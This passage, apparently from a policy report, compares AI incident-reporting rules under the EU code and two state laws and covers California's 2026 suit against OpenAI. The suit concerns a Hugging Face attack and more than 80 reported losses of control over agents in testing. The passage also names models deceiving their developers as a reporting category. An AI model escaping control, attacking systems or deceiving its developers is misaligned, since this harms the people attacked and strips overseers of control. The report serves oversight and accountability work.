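| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with later updates | The chain of events, a description of the available evidence, and a root-cause analysis | A description of the records, but not the records themselves |

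The EU code comes closest to what an investigator needs. Under the code, a root-cause analysis should cover the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act separately requires developers of the models the code covers to document and report serious incidents. A company that hasn't signed the code has to show that it complies with the Act in another way.

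The two state laws require much less. A statement that left out the worst part of an incident, as Cruise's did, could still cover every item on California's list. A short first report is reasonable given the early deadlines, since nobody could have reconstructed the Hugging Face attack in 72 hours. But neither law's list requires a fuller account once the company has one.

Many incidents also fall below the thresholds. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack that only steals data, like the one on Hugging Face, would have to qualify under another category, such as models that deceive their developers.

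Representative Suhas Subramanyam told the Times that he believed the OpenAI incident was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because reporting such incidents was still voluntary. He co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act and had asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, which would set up independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Both bills were still proposals in early September 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that leading AI companies have since signed a White House accord committing them to outside auditors, but that this oversight is also voluntary.

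### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance. The state wants court orders, repayment of money gained through the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

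The state argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Evidence about tendencies, such as earlier test results and security alerts, is directly relevant to that argument because it can show what OpenAI had reason to expect before July.

The complaint says that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, in the Hanoi newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, adds that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI may have withheld serious incidents, or its public count may have used a stricter definition. A list of all the cases, with the date and effects of each, would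 help show which.

OpenAI rejects the state's account. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, who said the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. The state replies, in effect, that those reports aren't enough. Its investigators had already served OpenAI with a subpoena, and they say the company still hasn't answered detailed questions about other incidents. No court had ruled on either claim when the state filed the suit.
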